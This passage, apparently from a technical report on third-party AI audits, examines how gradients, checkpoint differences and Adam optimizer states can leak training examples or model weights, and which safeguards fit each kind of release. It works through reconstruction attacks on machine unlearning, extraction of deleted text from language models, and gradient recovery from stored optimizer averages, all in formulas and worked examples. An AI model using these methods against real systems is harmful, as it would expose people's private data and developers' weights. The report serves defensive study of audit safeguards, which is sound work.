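On AG News, SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap between random and true data, using a tenth as many examples as the original fine-tuning. It closed less than half on DBPedia and IMDB. For the 1B model, a much simpler method that selected the most predictable texts had a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's, so SELECT's perplexity results are less impressive than they look. Morris and colleagues also describe the perplexity tests inconsistently. Their abstract describes MSMARCO, a collection of web passages, as the fine-tuning data, but their results section describes it as the pool that SELECT searched.

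None of this reconstructs the fine-tuning data. SELECT can only return texts that are already in its pool, so a letter that was never public cannot appear in the output. The selected texts were also not very similar to the originals. On a measure of the distance between two datasets' meanings, SELECT scored 1.07 for AG News and random selection scored 1.11. When Morris and colleagues replaced a selection entirely with true examples, the distance fell to 0.685. On the web documents, SELECT and random selection scored nearly the same, 1.329 and 1.331. The weight difference gave them a substitute dataset that someone could use to train a similar model.

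The result could be more serious if the pool contains true examples, for instance because somebody leaked them. Morris and colleagues tested pools in which leaked examples made up between about 10% and 90% of the texts. As the share rose, the selection became more accurate and more like the original data. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate true fine-tuning data in this way. However, random selection would also pick up more true examples as their share rose, so the trend alone does not show that SELECT can distinguish them from the other texts. If it can, it would be a form of membership inference.

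The choice of pool matters too. A classifier for AG News reached 79% when SELECT searched Wikipedia passages but only 36% when it searched film reviews. Results were also better when the target was trained with SGD than with Adam, as the arithmetic of Adam's steps would predict. Models trained on the selected texts had perplexities of 1.97 to 2.12 for SGD-trained targets and 2.15 to 2.38 for Adam-trained targets. The worst results, 2.44 to 2.73, came from targets trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

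The difference in weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version therefore helps an auditor infer what kind of data the developer used. An auditor who cannot get both sets of weights may still find similar clues by running both models and comparing their internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such clues in narrowly fine-tuned models.

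### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Most checkpoint differences mix the effects of many examples. A difference reveals much more about a single example when the developer changed the model because of that example. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask companies to delete their data, and *machine unlearning* tries to remove that data's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes less compute but may leave traces of the data. An auditor checking that a deletion worked would naturally ask for the weights from before and after.

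A straight line fitted to three points shows the danger. The points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the least-squares line is flat, at height 1. The person whose data is the third point asks for its deletion. The developer refits the line to the other two points, which lowers the intercept from 1 to 0 and leaves the slope at 0.

To undo the fitting, an attacker multiplies these changes by a table of totals from the original data:

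- Slope row: (sum of x²) × 0 + (sum of x) × 1 = 5 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3
- Intercept row: (sum of x) × 0 + (number of points) × 1 = 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3

Dividing the slope row by the intercept row gives x = 1, the deleted person's input. The intercept row also shows that the deleted point was 3 above the new line. That line is at height 0, so the point's y value was 3. The attacker has recovered the whole record, even though the developer deleted it perfectly.

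Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, introduced this attack on linear regression. A real attacker does not know the totals, but can estimate them from public data of the same kind. The attack was nearly perfect on linear regression, and Bertran and colleagues generalised it to other models with the approximation

n · H · (θ_before − θ_after) ≈ −∇θ L(θ_before; x, y)

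Here n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian of the average loss, which corresponds to the table of totals. The right-hand side is the deleted example's parameter gradient with its sign reversed. It equals the sum of the remaining examples' gradients because all n gradients sum to zero at a minimum of the loss. Once the attacker has this gradient, the problem becomes ordinary gradient inversion.

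Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on small classifiers of digits, clothing and photographs, which they fully retrained after each deletion. The reconstructions closely resembled the deleted images. The deletion itself created this exposure, since a model this simple normally reveals little about individuals. Leading membership tests did hardly better than guessing on a linear model trained on census data.

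Retraining from scratch probably gives better protection in deep networks than in linear models. A linear model always returns to the same best fit, but deep networks trained from different random starting weights end up with very different final weights, as Nguyen and colleagues note when explaining why a verifier cannot simply retrain the whole model and compare. This difference should hide the effect of one missing example, unless the developer restarted from the same checkpoint or only adjusted the existing weights.

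*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks on unlearning in deep networks. A server that hosted the model, and so had its weights from before and after unlearning, could recover what a deleted image looked like. A user who could only query the two versions could infer the deleted example's label. The user first prepares inputs that probe the original model's behaviour for each class, then checks which class the new model predicts with less confidence. Hu and colleagues report that both attacks worked against exact and approximate unlearning.

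Approximate unlearning usually does two things at once. It raises the loss on the deleted examples and keeps training on some of the others to preserve accuracy. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, write the change in weights as

Δθ ≈ −η (g_retain − α · g_forget)

where g_retain is the gradient on the retained examples, g_forget is the gradient on the deleted one, and α sets how strongly the developer pushes it out. Inverting Δθ directly works poorly because the retained examples get in the way.

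Their attack computes gradients on 100 sample inputs from other data, using the model from before and after unlearning. Directions that remain prominent after unlearning probably belong to retained data, so the attacker removes them from Δθ and keeps those that were prominent only before. Like shadow gradients, these gradients only help the attacker interpret the private information, which comes from the two sets of weights.

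The reconstructions were still poor, with an average PSNR of 10.7 for ImageNet photographs, barely above the 10 that Fan and colleagues regard as meaningless. The attacker also knew the deleted photograph's label and drew its 100 samples from the training data, advantages that an outsider might lack. Recognising a deleted example was easier than rebuilding it. A membership test that used a candidate image and both sets of weights had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on which of six unlearning methods the developer had used.

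For language models, an attacker may not need the weights at all. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. If the old model liked a token much more than the new one does, the token probably came from the deleted text. Their attack scores each token as

log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

where w sets how much to exaggerate the difference. Suppose the old model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5 and "Thursday" 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. On its own, the old model would continue with "Tuesday". With w = 2, the score is equivalent to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.5 for "Tuesday" and 0.9 for "Thursday", so the attack picks "Thursday". It ignores tokens that the old model considered very unlikely, since otherwise rare words could win by accident.

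Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on three benchmarks, then fine-tuned them again with a tenth of the data deleted. The attacker had the first half of each deleted passage and tried to reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 38.4% | 43.8% |
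| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new model alone gave exact continuations at most 1.3% of the time, so the deletion had worked by the usual standard. The attack relies on someone having kept the old version. It helped most when the old model had memorised the passages moderately well, because an attacker can extract thoroughly memorised passages from the old model alone. The attacker needs token probabilities and the start of each passage, but no weights or gradients. Letting an auditor query both versions instead of downloading them is therefore not enough to make a deletion audit safe.

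Queries can reveal even more with some simpler models. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each input the label of the most similar training example. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that querying such a classifier before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted example completely.

### What Adam's stored averages contain

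Shi and colleagues observed that reversing Adam requires its intermediate states. An auditor who receives the optimizer state with each checkpoint has exactly those. For every weight, Adam updates its running average of gradients m by the rule

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient of the current batch and β₁ is usually 0.9. If an auditor has the averages from two consecutive steps, the gradient is the only unknown:

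gₜ = (mₜ − β₁ · mₜ₋₁) / (1 − β₁)

For example, if one weight's average goes from 0.20 to 0.23, its gradient was (0.23 − 0.9 × 0.20) / 0.1 = 0.5. Repeating this for every weight gives the batch's full training gradient, exact apart from rounding. The auditor doesn't need the earlier history of the run because mₜ₋₁ already summarises it. If the developer clips gradients before passing them to Adam, the auditor recovers the clipped gradient, whose entries have the same ratios to each other as those of the unclipped one.

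Recovering the first step's gradient requires only one optimizer state, because the average starts at zero. In the neuron example, Adam's first step moved the weights to (0.6, 0.9) and the bias to 0.1, which revealed only the signs of the features. The stored averages after that step are a tenth of the gradient, (−0.45, 0.15) for the weights and −0.15 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives (3, −1), the complete private input. Habani and colleagues found that a finished model's weights revealed the least when the developer trained it with Adam, but Adam offers little protection if the developer also shares its state.

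A single state from later in training is a weighted average of many gradients. The latest batch has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. The last ten batches make up about 65% of the total weight, and the last 44 about 99%. The average is similar to a checkpoint difference over a few dozen SGD steps, except that recent batches count for more.

How much the mixing helps depends on batch size. In a fine-tuning run with batches of 4,000 tokens, a single state combines gradients from at least 40,000 tokens. In a model as wide as Kimi K2, that is more than five times the rank limit of the span test. Two consecutive states are enough to isolate the gradient of one batch, whose 4,000 tokens are well below the limit. In pretraining, isolating a batch makes little difference to today's attacks, because a single batch is already too large for them.

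If the two states are further apart, the same subtraction leaves a weighted sum of the gradients from the batches between them. The earlier state soon stops being useful, because its share of the later one falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, after 50 steps, the length of Nguyen and colleagues' segments. An auditor can also combine one full optimizer state with the weights from immediately before and after the next step. Adam's formula then again has only one unknown per weight, although the equation can have two solutions.

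Rounding sets a limit on the subtraction. If each stored average could be wrong by up to e, the error in the recovered gradient could be as large as

(e + 0.9e) / 0.1 = 19e

Suppose the file keeps only two decimal places, so that 0.20 and 0.23 could each be wrong by 0.005. The recovered gradient is then 0.5 plus or minus 0.095. With 32-bit numbers, the worst error is about a millionth of the average's size, too small to matter for most attacks. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it is about 7%. Such errors act like added noise, which hurts DAGER far more than TIGER. These figures assume the worst case, in which the rounding error grows 19-fold. If the developer trains with the rounded averages themselves, the earlier average is exact for this purpose, and the error grows only tenfold.

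Adam's second running average follows the same rule, with squared gradients:

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

A common value for β₂ is 0.999. If v goes from 0.10 to 0.10015, then gₜ² = (0.10015 − 0.0999) / 0.001 = 0.25. Squaring removes the sign, so the gradient was either 0.5 or −0.5. The recovered squares are also much more sensitive to errors in the stored values, which can grow 1,999-fold. Rounding both values of v to three decimal places makes them equal and gives a gradient of about 0.32 in size instead of 0.5. A single saved v is a very long average of squared gradients, with 0.1% of the weight on the latest batch and 63% on the last 1,000.

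The second average has a different use for an attacker because it retains information from many past steps. It stays at zero for any weight whose gradient has always been zero. The embedding table's averages could therefore expose fine-tuning data, much as the table's gradient could expose a hidden prompt. Unless the model reuses the table for its outputs, the row of averages for a token that never occurred in the data stays at zero, so the state saved at the end of a short run could show which tokens did occur. This follows from Adam's update rule and the way embedding tables work, but no experiment has tested it.

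No published attack appears to start from stored optimizer states, probably because almost all of this research is on federated learning, which rarely exposes them. In *HO-FL* (2026), for example, each client resets its averages to zero at the start of every round and never sends them to the server. Shi and colleagues come closest, but they designed their attack so that the server would not need the optimizer's history.

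An auditor with two consecutive optimizer states can recover an ordinary training gradient by subtraction, so the lack of a dedicated attack offers little protection. The risk from a single state is less certain. SOMP and DAGER both recovered text from the combined effect of dozens of steps, but those were plain updates on small datasets, and nobody has tried either attack on Adam's weighted average of gradients. A developer that shares a fine-tuned model's last checkpoint with the optimizer state attached discloses a blend of the gradients from the last few dozen batches. The auditor would rarely need the optimizer state unless it planned to resume the training.

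## Safeguards for each kind of gradient access

Published proposals for auditor access treat gradients mainly as a threat to the secrecy of a model's weights. That concern is appropriate for gradients that an auditor computes on its own inputs. Training gradients, checkpoints and optimizer states can also expose the developer's training examples, and a safeguard for either the weights or the examples may not protect the other.

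### Risks that access proposals name

Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest kind because activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even the weights. For internal parameters, they cite Milli and colleagues, who reconstructed small networks from input gradients. The attack they cite for embedding layers is weaker evidence about gradients, because they say elsewhere that it uses token probabilities, which a grey-box auditor already has. They propose on-site evaluations and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers.

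Keeping the weights on a server does not guarantee they stay secret. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that an auditor may be able to reconstruct a model from the products of its weights and the activations they multiply. Suppose a neuron with weights (0.5, 1) receives the auditor's input (1, 2). The products are 0.5 and 2, and dividing each by its input value gives the weights. Gradient times input, a common attribution method, returns these products, so an auditor might request them for an ordinary saliency map.

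*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system that runs a genetics model on encrypted data. The client, who owns the data, sees the activations at every nonlinear step, which splits the network into shallow segments. A determined client can then recover each segment's weights with regression that takes little compute, even though the weights never leave the server.

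Parameter gradients could allow the same attack on a fully connected network. Dividing a layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the layer's input, so a single gradient on the auditor's own example can reveal the activations at every layer. A neuron with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 unknowns, including its bias, and each query that activates it gives one equation. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The attack would be much harder on a language model, where each layer's gradient mixes many tokens.

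These warnings all concern the model, and they all apply to auditor-chosen inputs. The Royal United Services Institute report by Hurel and colleagues does not rate gradients separately from other model internals, and its risk matrix does not clearly cover training gradients. A developer who classed training gradients as model internals would guard against theft of the weights but could overlook the need to protect the examples in each batch. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want to test them with data from real evaluations.

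The table matches each kind of release with the safeguards that address its main risk.

| Release | What it mainly exposes | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the auditor's own inputs | The weights, and whatever they have memorised | Query limits, summaries or projections, analysis inside an enclave |
| Training gradients | The examples in each batch | Averaging, differential privacy, on-site inspection |
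| Checkpoints | The examples used between two saves | Wider spacing, queries instead of weights |
| Optimizer states | The examples in recent batches | Leaving them out, or never releasing consecutive ones |

### Gradients on the auditor's own inputs

A limit on the number of queries does little to stop someone from copying a small model, since Milli and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 10 gradient queries. Copying a language model with 7 billion weights would take at least 1,700 queries on prompts of 1,000 tokens, if each weight requires one number from the gradients. But a limit below 1,700 would rule out a normal audit, because an adversarial search with 500 steps on each of 100 requests uses 50,000 gradients.

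Returning less from each query is usually a better option. If the interface adds up the gradient's entries into one score per token, the minimum rises from 1,700 queries to 7 million. Saliency maps lose little, because they normally show one score per token, but adversarial search loses the detail it needs to choose new tokens. The developer's server could instead keep the gradient, rank the possible token swaps itself and return the best few. The auditor would then have to trust the server's calculations and use only the search methods it supports.

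For tests that compare gradients, the developer can return a random projection of each one. The server multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it to perhaps 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. The typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the auditor cannot rely on smaller differences. The auditor also cannot tell which weights made two gradients similar.

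Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests there, and submit them to run on the real model. But a test that works on the mock model might fail on the real one, where the auditor has less freedom to find out why. Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request, since some harmless-looking outputs reveal more about the weights than others.

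Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns. This could reveal an attempt to copy the model, but it would also show the developer the auditor's test questions unless someone else reviewed the logs.

### Noise in the wrong place

Some proposals for deeper audits would add differentially private noise to the results an evaluator receives. Adding noise makes sense if the result is a statistic about private records, such as an average over users' conversations, but it is poorly suited to gradients on the auditor's own inputs.

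For the earlier neuron with weights (0.5, 1) and the auditor's input (1, 2), the gradient of the output with respect to the input is (0.5, 1), which correctly shows that the second feature has twice the effect of the first. If the developer adds noise of (0.6, −0.8), an ordinary draw when the standard deviation is 1, the auditor gets (1.1, 0.2), and the first feature seems to matter more than five times as much as the second. The noise makes the attribution wrong without protecting any private example, because the auditor supplied the only example used to compute this gradient.

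The noise makes it harder to recover the weights or run a membership test, but this protection is temporary if the interface draws new noise for every query. The auditor can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. This restores the attribution, but also the threat to the weights. Lasting protection would also require a query limit.

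The noise also does not automatically provide a differential privacy guarantee for the training data. The developer would have to scale it to the largest change that one training record could make to the gradient through its effect on the weights, which is hard to calculate for a deep network. Training the model with differential privacy avoids this problem, because the guarantee then covers the weights and everything computed from them. The auditor can therefore have exact gradients on its own inputs, but the model is usually less accurate.

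### Training gradients

Averaging gradients before release is the easiest protection to add to a large training run, because the developer's system already averages them at every step. The auditor can then no longer trace a behaviour to a particular sequence or, if the average covers several steps, to a particular batch. The developer should also decide in advance which gradients to average together, so that the auditor cannot isolate an example by subtracting overlapping averages.

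Averaging is much less reliable on a small fine-tuning set, as SOMP's recovery of film reviews from combined updates showed. A random projection would not necessarily help either, because an attacker who knows the matrix can apply it to a dummy gradient and match the results. Specifying a text of 32 tokens takes only about 550 bits, and 4,096 numbers can hold far more. No experiment described here tests this attack, but a developer should not assume that shortening a gradient makes it safe.

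Differential privacy suits training gradients well because they are computed from private examples that need protection. The developer can use DP-SGD for the whole run, or train normally and add noise only to the auditor's copy of the gradients. The second option doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but if the log contains only averaged gradients, the developer would have to recompute the individual gradients from a checkpoint to clip them.

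*DataGuard* (2026) proposes a chip that would enforce these rules by stopping any application that tries to send out gradients without noise, skips clipping, or trains for longer than the privacy budget allows. Such a chip could let an auditor run its own analysis code on private examples without the developer having to trust that code.

Differential privacy can impede an audit because it hides the influence of individual examples, which may be what the auditor is looking for. At ε = 1, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, so the auditor would learn very little about a single planted document. With ten planted documents, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the auditor might find them. The noise also prevents the auditor from checking a training record by exact recalculation.

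For work that needs exact gradients, the auditor can inspect them at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues argue that on-site access is more flexible than a remote interface and less likely to cause a leak. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. An auditor who cannot take files away also cannot keep a log of gradients until better inversion attacks appear. An inspector could still run an inversion attack on site, so the developer has to control the software used there as well as access to the building. The visit also takes staff time from both sides.

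If the auditor has edited or fine-tuned the model, the developer should compute gradients on hidden data only at the original weights. Otherwise the auditor could change the model to make those gradients leak more. This restriction also prevents the auditor from measuring how its changes affect the model's response to the hidden data.

Some audits don't need training gradients. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which evaluators queried a non-public training dataset without access to the model or the sensitive data. An auditor who wants to know whether a dataset contains hazardous material could query it this way, though the result would not show what the model learned from that material.

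### Checkpoints and optimizer states

Spacing checkpoints further apart mixes more batches into each difference. The auditor then knows less precisely when a behaviour appeared, and checking a training record takes more compute. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, each check would take 20 times as many steps as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

Wider spacing between released checkpoints cannot protect a deleted example if the developer releases the weights from immediately before and after the deletion. It also gives little protection to a small dataset that is repeated many times in training.

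The developer can instead keep the weights and let the auditor query each checkpoint. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could prove a developer ran particular automated evaluations at regular intervals during training, without revealing the model. The auditor could follow how a capability developed but could not examine the weights. In a deletion audit, queries could still expose the deleted text. Wu and colleagues extracted such text by comparing the token probabilities of two versions of a model. To reduce this risk, the developer could return a single score for all the deleted passages, but the auditor would not learn which ones the model still retains.

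Leaving out optimizer states costs an audit nothing unless the auditor has to resume the training, for instance to check the developer's training record.

In that case, the developer can provide one optimizer state at the start of each segment and only the weights at the end. Each segment should cover many steps, because one full state combined with the weights from the next step can reveal a single batch's gradient. For a small private dataset, even a long segment may reveal too much, and it would be safer to repeat the training somewhere the auditor cannot export the files.

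### Enclaves and output controls

An enclave can hide the weights from the auditor while the audit runs, but it does not protect information in the outputs that the two sides agree to release. If those outputs include the gradient of a private batch, the auditor can invert it as easily as without an enclave, so the developer also needs rules about which outputs may leave the enclave.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines both. Its design has an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which gives the auditor analytical signals from inside the model without the raw parameters, and a controlled exit for data, which limits how much of the model an auditor could extract. The system can be set up in three ways, which divide trust between the parties differently. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is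 ready for production, but the interface is still a design that has yet to be built and tested.

Limiting the volume of outgoing data is not enough to protect private text. At one megabyte a day, directly copying a model with 7 billion weights would take about 38 years, since the weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. But a private letter may take up only two kilobytes, about the same as a saliency map for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. To protect the letter, the developer has to check which examples went into each output.

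*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The design would give auditors input gradients, activations and some ability to steer the model. It does not include parameter gradients, so auditors could run attribution and adversarial search but not the membership tests that depend on those gradients.

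Pour Demain tested part of this design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using an enclave service from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. The enclave slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. When tools were attached to record activations, the enclave added 33.4%, because the tools made the processor send many more instructions to the graphics chips, and the enclave encrypts that traffic. In another set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with both the tools and the enclave, so most of the delay came from the tools. The tests did not include gradients, which require a backward pass through the model and more memory.

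*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that, to keep enclaves fast, hardware makers have given up some resistance to physical attacks. When the developer owns the machine, this is mainly a problem for the auditor, because the auditor's secret questions are on it.

Both sides also have to agree on what an enclave may run. In the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, each side could approve or deny every computation, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). This approval step would let a developer reject a gradient request that involved private examples. The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. *Double Blind Evals*, the 2026 paper on Google DeepMind's pilots, reports that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. The system it describes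 also has to run across clusters of many machines before it can handle the largest models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has deployed. The gap is especially wide for gradients, because none of these enclave trials reported sending one to an auditor. No one has yet tested the trials' output controls by trying to reconstruct a model's weights or a training example from the gradients they let through.
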